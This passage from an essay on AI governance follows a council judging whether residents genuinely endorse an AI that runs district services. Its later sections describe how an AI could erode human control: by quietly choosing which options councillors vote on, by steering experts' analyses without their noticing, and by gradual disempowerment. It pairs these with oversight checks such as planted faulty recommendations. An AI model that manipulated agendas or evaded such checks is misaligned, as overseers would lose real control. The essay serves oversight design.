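If the AI only books plumbers, both harms are small and roughly equal, so the council needs $p$ to be above 50%. If the AI can stop someone's benefits, the council might set $A$ at 9 and $B$ at 1, because a wrongful cut can leave a person without food, while a human officer could take over the decision with little disruption. It would then need $p$ to be 90%. If the AI schedules care visits, removing it could do more harm than keeping an unwanted scheduler, because visits would be missed during the change. With $A$ at 2 and $B$ at 6, a $p$ of 25% is enough.

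People will judge these harms differently, but writing both down at least stops the council from considering only the more visible mistake. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the people who wanted to keep it protested loudly. Frightened residents will not protest against the district's AI, so if keeping it is a mistake, the council will hear little about it. In prison research the opposite mistake was easier to see, because scandals exposed abusive trials while few people noticed the sick prisoners who were never invited into useful ones.

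The council can often reduce one harm without adding much of the other. It could let the AI go on scheduling visits but give residents a quick way to appeal to an officer, which would protect those who don't endorse the AI's control with almost no burden on the rest.

### Who has to prove endorsement

If approval is uninformative and no better evidence is available, the side with the burden of proof loses. The AI therefore stays in control if its critics must prove that residents don't endorse it, but not if its operator must prove that they do.

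There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the operator, as the 1976 commission did with researchers in prisons. The operator can change the conditions that make approval hard to read, and if residents had to prove coercion, the operator would gain by keeping poor records. There is also a moral reason. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) argues that having power over people is open to objection even when it is used for good ends, because it threatens their freedom, equality and ability to govern themselves. The objection can be answered, but whoever holds the power has to answer it. On this account, power needs more justification the more it can do to a person, the more of her life it covers and the more people it reaches.

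The council should attach the burden of proof to particular powers, whoever holds them, to avoid favouring the old housing office. An officer who can stop benefits without appeal should have to justify that power too. The burden should never fall on individual residents, so a woman who says she likes the AI does not have to prove she means it.

The evidence of endorsement should be stronger when control is hard to reverse, because a mistake then lasts longer. Suppose an unwanted power does one unit of harm a year and removing a wanted one does four units in total. If the council can correct its mistake after a year, it should keep the power only if the probability that people endorse it is above 20%. If correcting the mistake would take 20 years, the threshold rises to 83%. Two of the European Commission's advisory groups took a similar position in November. Their joint statement holds that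 deployments that are difficult to reverse need stronger testing, oversight and safeguards, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026).

Withdrawing an AI can also be irreversible. A company that permanently deletes an AI companion's memories can't restore them if it later learns that the user was right to value them. A regulator therefore needs stronger justification to order deletion than to order a three-month pause.

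### The charge of paternalism

The man with the wheelchair ramp could reasonably be angry that the council treats his neighbour's approval as better evidence than his own because the neighbour has less to lose. He uses the AI every day and knows far more about it than the neighbour, who calls it twice a year about a tap. If the council applies that rule generally, disabled, poor and lonely people, who have often been told that they don't know their own minds, will have the least influence over the systems that affect them most.

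When the council holds a ballot on the AI, each resident's vote counts equally. The council discounts a resident's approval only when it uses a survey run by the AI as evidence of what people think. The discount reflects the conditions under which the resident answered, and the council can improve those conditions and ask again.

His reliance on the AI isn't a reason to discount his approval either. Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to an AI isn't disempowering or a problem in itself, but becomes disempowering if it distorts people's beliefs, values or actions.

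The objection still applies to the tests themselves. Three months away from the AI would be much harder on the wheelchair user than on his neighbour, so he should be free to refuse, and the council should pay him if he agrees. If the council believed complaints from dependent people but doubted their praise, it would tend to close the services they most want to keep. Asking them what they would lose, and helping them to widen their options, as Khader recommends, gives them more say than guessing what they would want if they were free.

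### Tests that no approval could pass

A determined sceptic can explain away any evidence that residents endorse an AI's control. If residents approve in a secret ballot, the sceptic can say that the AI misled them. If they still approve after hearing an independent account, the sceptic can say that they have adapted to the AI's control, and if they go back after three months away, that they are dependent on it. No evidence could then refute the sceptic's position.

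Even without such a sceptic, a council could accidentally set too strict a standard. Suppose each of the five tests passes 90% of the people who genuinely endorse the AI's control, and the tests' errors are independent. If the council requires a resident to pass all five, it will accept only 59% of genuine endorsers, because $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. It should therefore weigh the results together instead of rejecting anyone who fails a single test.

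The council should also write down in advance which result it will accept as endorsement. To check that the standard is achievable, it could run the same tests on residents' support for the district nurses. Residents depend on the nurses too, but hardly anyone suspects the nurses of manipulating them. If support for the nurses drops from 95% to 60% under the tests, a drop from 92% to 60% for the AI is more likely to reflect harsh tests than false approval.

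The verdict can be more detailed than yes or no. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) holds that legitimacy comes in degrees and that a complex system can do better in some respects than in others. The council might conclude that residents clearly endorse the AI's control over repairs, probably endorse its control over care visits, and have given no usable answer about benefits.

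### When one person's yes costs someone else

Even if every test goes well and 920 residents turn out to endorse the AI's control, Lazar would deny that their consent alone justifies it. One reason is that a person's consent affects people who never gave theirs. When someone shares data with a platform, it can be used to infer things about other people, and she has no authority to accept that on their behalf. A resident who lets the AI read her messages also exposes whatever her brother has written to her, and if she agrees to a rule that moves her up the repair queue, somebody else moves down.

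The other reason is that consent justifies something only if the person had a reasonable alternative. Lazar thinks that leaving the digital world altogether is too great a sacrifice to count as one. He doubts that better consent forms would solve these problems, though he doesn't rule it out. The argument about alternatives is weaker for a budgeting app with ten competitors than for a system that runs a whole district.

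Approval can still help justify the AI's power if people give it collectively. Lazar argues that the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation. As with consent, people can't properly authorise what they know nothing about, and they can withdraw their authorisation later. Authorisation must also be public. In his example, a town uses a computer to appoint 100 litter constables in secret and keeps no record of the choice. The appointees start giving orders the next day, but nobody can tell whether they are real constables, and Lazar concludes that the town gave them no authority.

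A secret ballot meets this requirement if the council keeps each vote private but publishes the question, the vote total and the exact powers that a yes vote would grant. The losing side must accept the result, as in any election, but keeps its rights. A majority could not, for instance, vote to take away the right to appeal from residents who opposed the AI.

Some philosophers hold that using power wisely is enough to justify it. Lazar disagrees, and *Automatic Authorities* gives the example of Google and Apple during the Covid pandemic. Apps that warned people of contact with an infected person could work well only with the companies' Bluetooth system, which the companies designed in a way that protected privacy but somewhat hindered manual contact tracing. They may have made the right trade-off, but Lazar objects that public health authorities in democracies should have made it instead.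 Favourable ratings from the apps' users would not have answered that objection.

### Overseers who depend on the AI

The procedure assumes the council can judge the results for itself. But its officers may use the same AI to analyse the ballot, and the council's budget may depend on the savings.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far experts let an AI make their judgements. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse a dataset with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. On four analytical choices and the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option.

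On the analytical choices, the experts went along with the agent 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

Both options were defensible, so the experts did not make mistakes by agreeing. But another coin flip could have produced a different analysis, and the experts' own accounts would often have given an overseer no hint of it. The study was small and nobody in it depended on the agent, so it can't show what years of reliance would do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI weakens the skills that oversight requires. They want developers and employers to design systems and working practices that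 keep those skills in use, since putting a person in charge doesn't make the oversight reliable.

The council's analysts could write down their methods before they open the data or consult an AI. Two teams could then work separately, with agents instructed to favour opposite options. If the teams reach opposite conclusions, the council will know that the evidence has not settled the matter. Officers could also allocate a few care visits by hand every week to stay in practice.

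If the councillors can't manage without the AI, their vote to renew it needs the same scrutiny as a resident's approval. The final judgement should then go to people who would lose nothing if the AI were removed, such as a court or a panel from a district that uses a different system. A district that uses the same AI would be a poor choice, because its councillors may also depend on it and overlook the same problems. The court or panel would know less about local services, so it should hear from residents directly.

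### An AI that chooses the options

Overseers can also lose influence without noticing, even while they keep voting. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to measure this loss using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle a matter if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. The model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

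In a council of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. An AI with one seat belongs to six of them. If copies of one AI hold three seats and always vote alike, they decide everything. That would match the model's end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. A human dictator would match it too, so the coalition's composition matters as well as its size.

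Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people lose influence. Organisations can remove humans from decisions, organisations can give AI systems a share in decisions, or an AI can control the agenda by shaping which alternatives reach the people who decide. Agenda control is the hardest to notice. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains that people don't know about the options an AI has excluded, and that the change may feel like a relief because decisions become easier.

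An AI that chooses which options people vote on can determine the result even when every vote is honest. In one example, three equal groups of councillors rank three housing plans. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three groups therefore prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the AI puts forward only A and B, A wins. If it puts forward B and C, B wins, and if it puts forward C and A, C wins. Each winner has a two-thirds majority, and the councillors might sincerely approve of how the AI prepares their meetings.

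An overseer could require the AI to record the options it discards, and have someone else restore a few at random before each meeting. If councillors often choose a restored option, the AI has been leaving out things they want. This wouldn't catch options the AI never generated, so the council should sometimes ask residents or outside planners for proposals.

Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. A low override rate, like a high approval rate, is ambiguous because the recommendations may simply be good. To check, the council could plant 20 faulty recommendations among the real ones. Officers who rarely override the AI but catch 18 of the 20 are paying attention, while officers who catch three are probably approving whatever they see.

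The model gives overseers something to measure if they worry about gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues predict as AI replaces human labour. They argue that the pressures in different parts of society reinforce one another, and that those who resist risk being replaced by those who don't. For example, a business that keeps more people in charge may lose customers to cheaper rivals. The model doesn't show that people are losing influence now, and RAND is still developing audits based on it.

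Approval is a poor safeguard against a gradual loss of control because people can sensibly approve of every step. If a council hands a tenth of its remaining decisions to an AI each year, it will hold about 35% of them after ten years, though residents may never have considered a proposal to give up the other 65%. The council should ask residents about the total as well as the latest step. Sharma and colleagues add that teams of people and AI could outcompete purely human ones even if the AI had distorted the values behind their work, which would spread the distortion beyond the original conversations.

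Voters can take these powers back, as in ordinary delegation, only if somebody still knows how to use them. RAND's report recommends testing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary skills and institutions. The district could run its services without the AI for two weeks every year to test whether the council could still manage. This would also give residents some of the time away from the AI that they need to judge it.

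### Deciding without approval

Sometimes every test will fail or be impossible to run, and the council will have to decide as if nobody had answered the survey. It can still audit what the AI does, using records that the AI can't edit, to check how long people wait for care, how many benefit decisions are wrong, and whether people with similar needs get similar treatment.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why such checks matter. An automated system sent debt notices to benefit recipients it classed as overpaid. Lazar writes that its errors fell most heavily on those least able to bear them, and that a class action exposed its use of income averaging as unjustified. Averaging can produce a false debt because someone who earns $26,000 in half a year and then loses her job appears to earn $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights in which she had no income and properly claimed benefits.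 Anyone who compared a few notices with payslips could have found the fault, whatever recipients thought of the system.

Complaints provide other evidence, but frightened people rarely complain. An auditor should therefore also review a random sample of decisions. If 8% of the sampled decisions are wrong and residents complain about only 1% of all decisions, at least seven out of eight errors produce no complaint.

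*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends that people get a short, plain-language letter explaining any decision with serious consequences, and an impartial review by a published deadline. If the reviewer finds a mistake, the remedy should correct the rule as well as the individual decision, so that it also helps people who never complained.

Audits work best where someone can check whether the AI was right. Patients can reasonably accept a drug that nobody fully understands if trials show that it works and they have good reason to trust their doctors. But if the AI refuses a man a flat because it predicts he would fall behind on the rent, nobody will ever find out whether the prediction was right. An officer should make decisions like that and give reasons the applicant can challenge.

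Good results would justify keeping the service running, but they would not show that residents had authorised the AI to run it. The council could renew the system for six months at a time, limit it to decisions that an officer can reverse, and hold another ballot once residents can safely say no.
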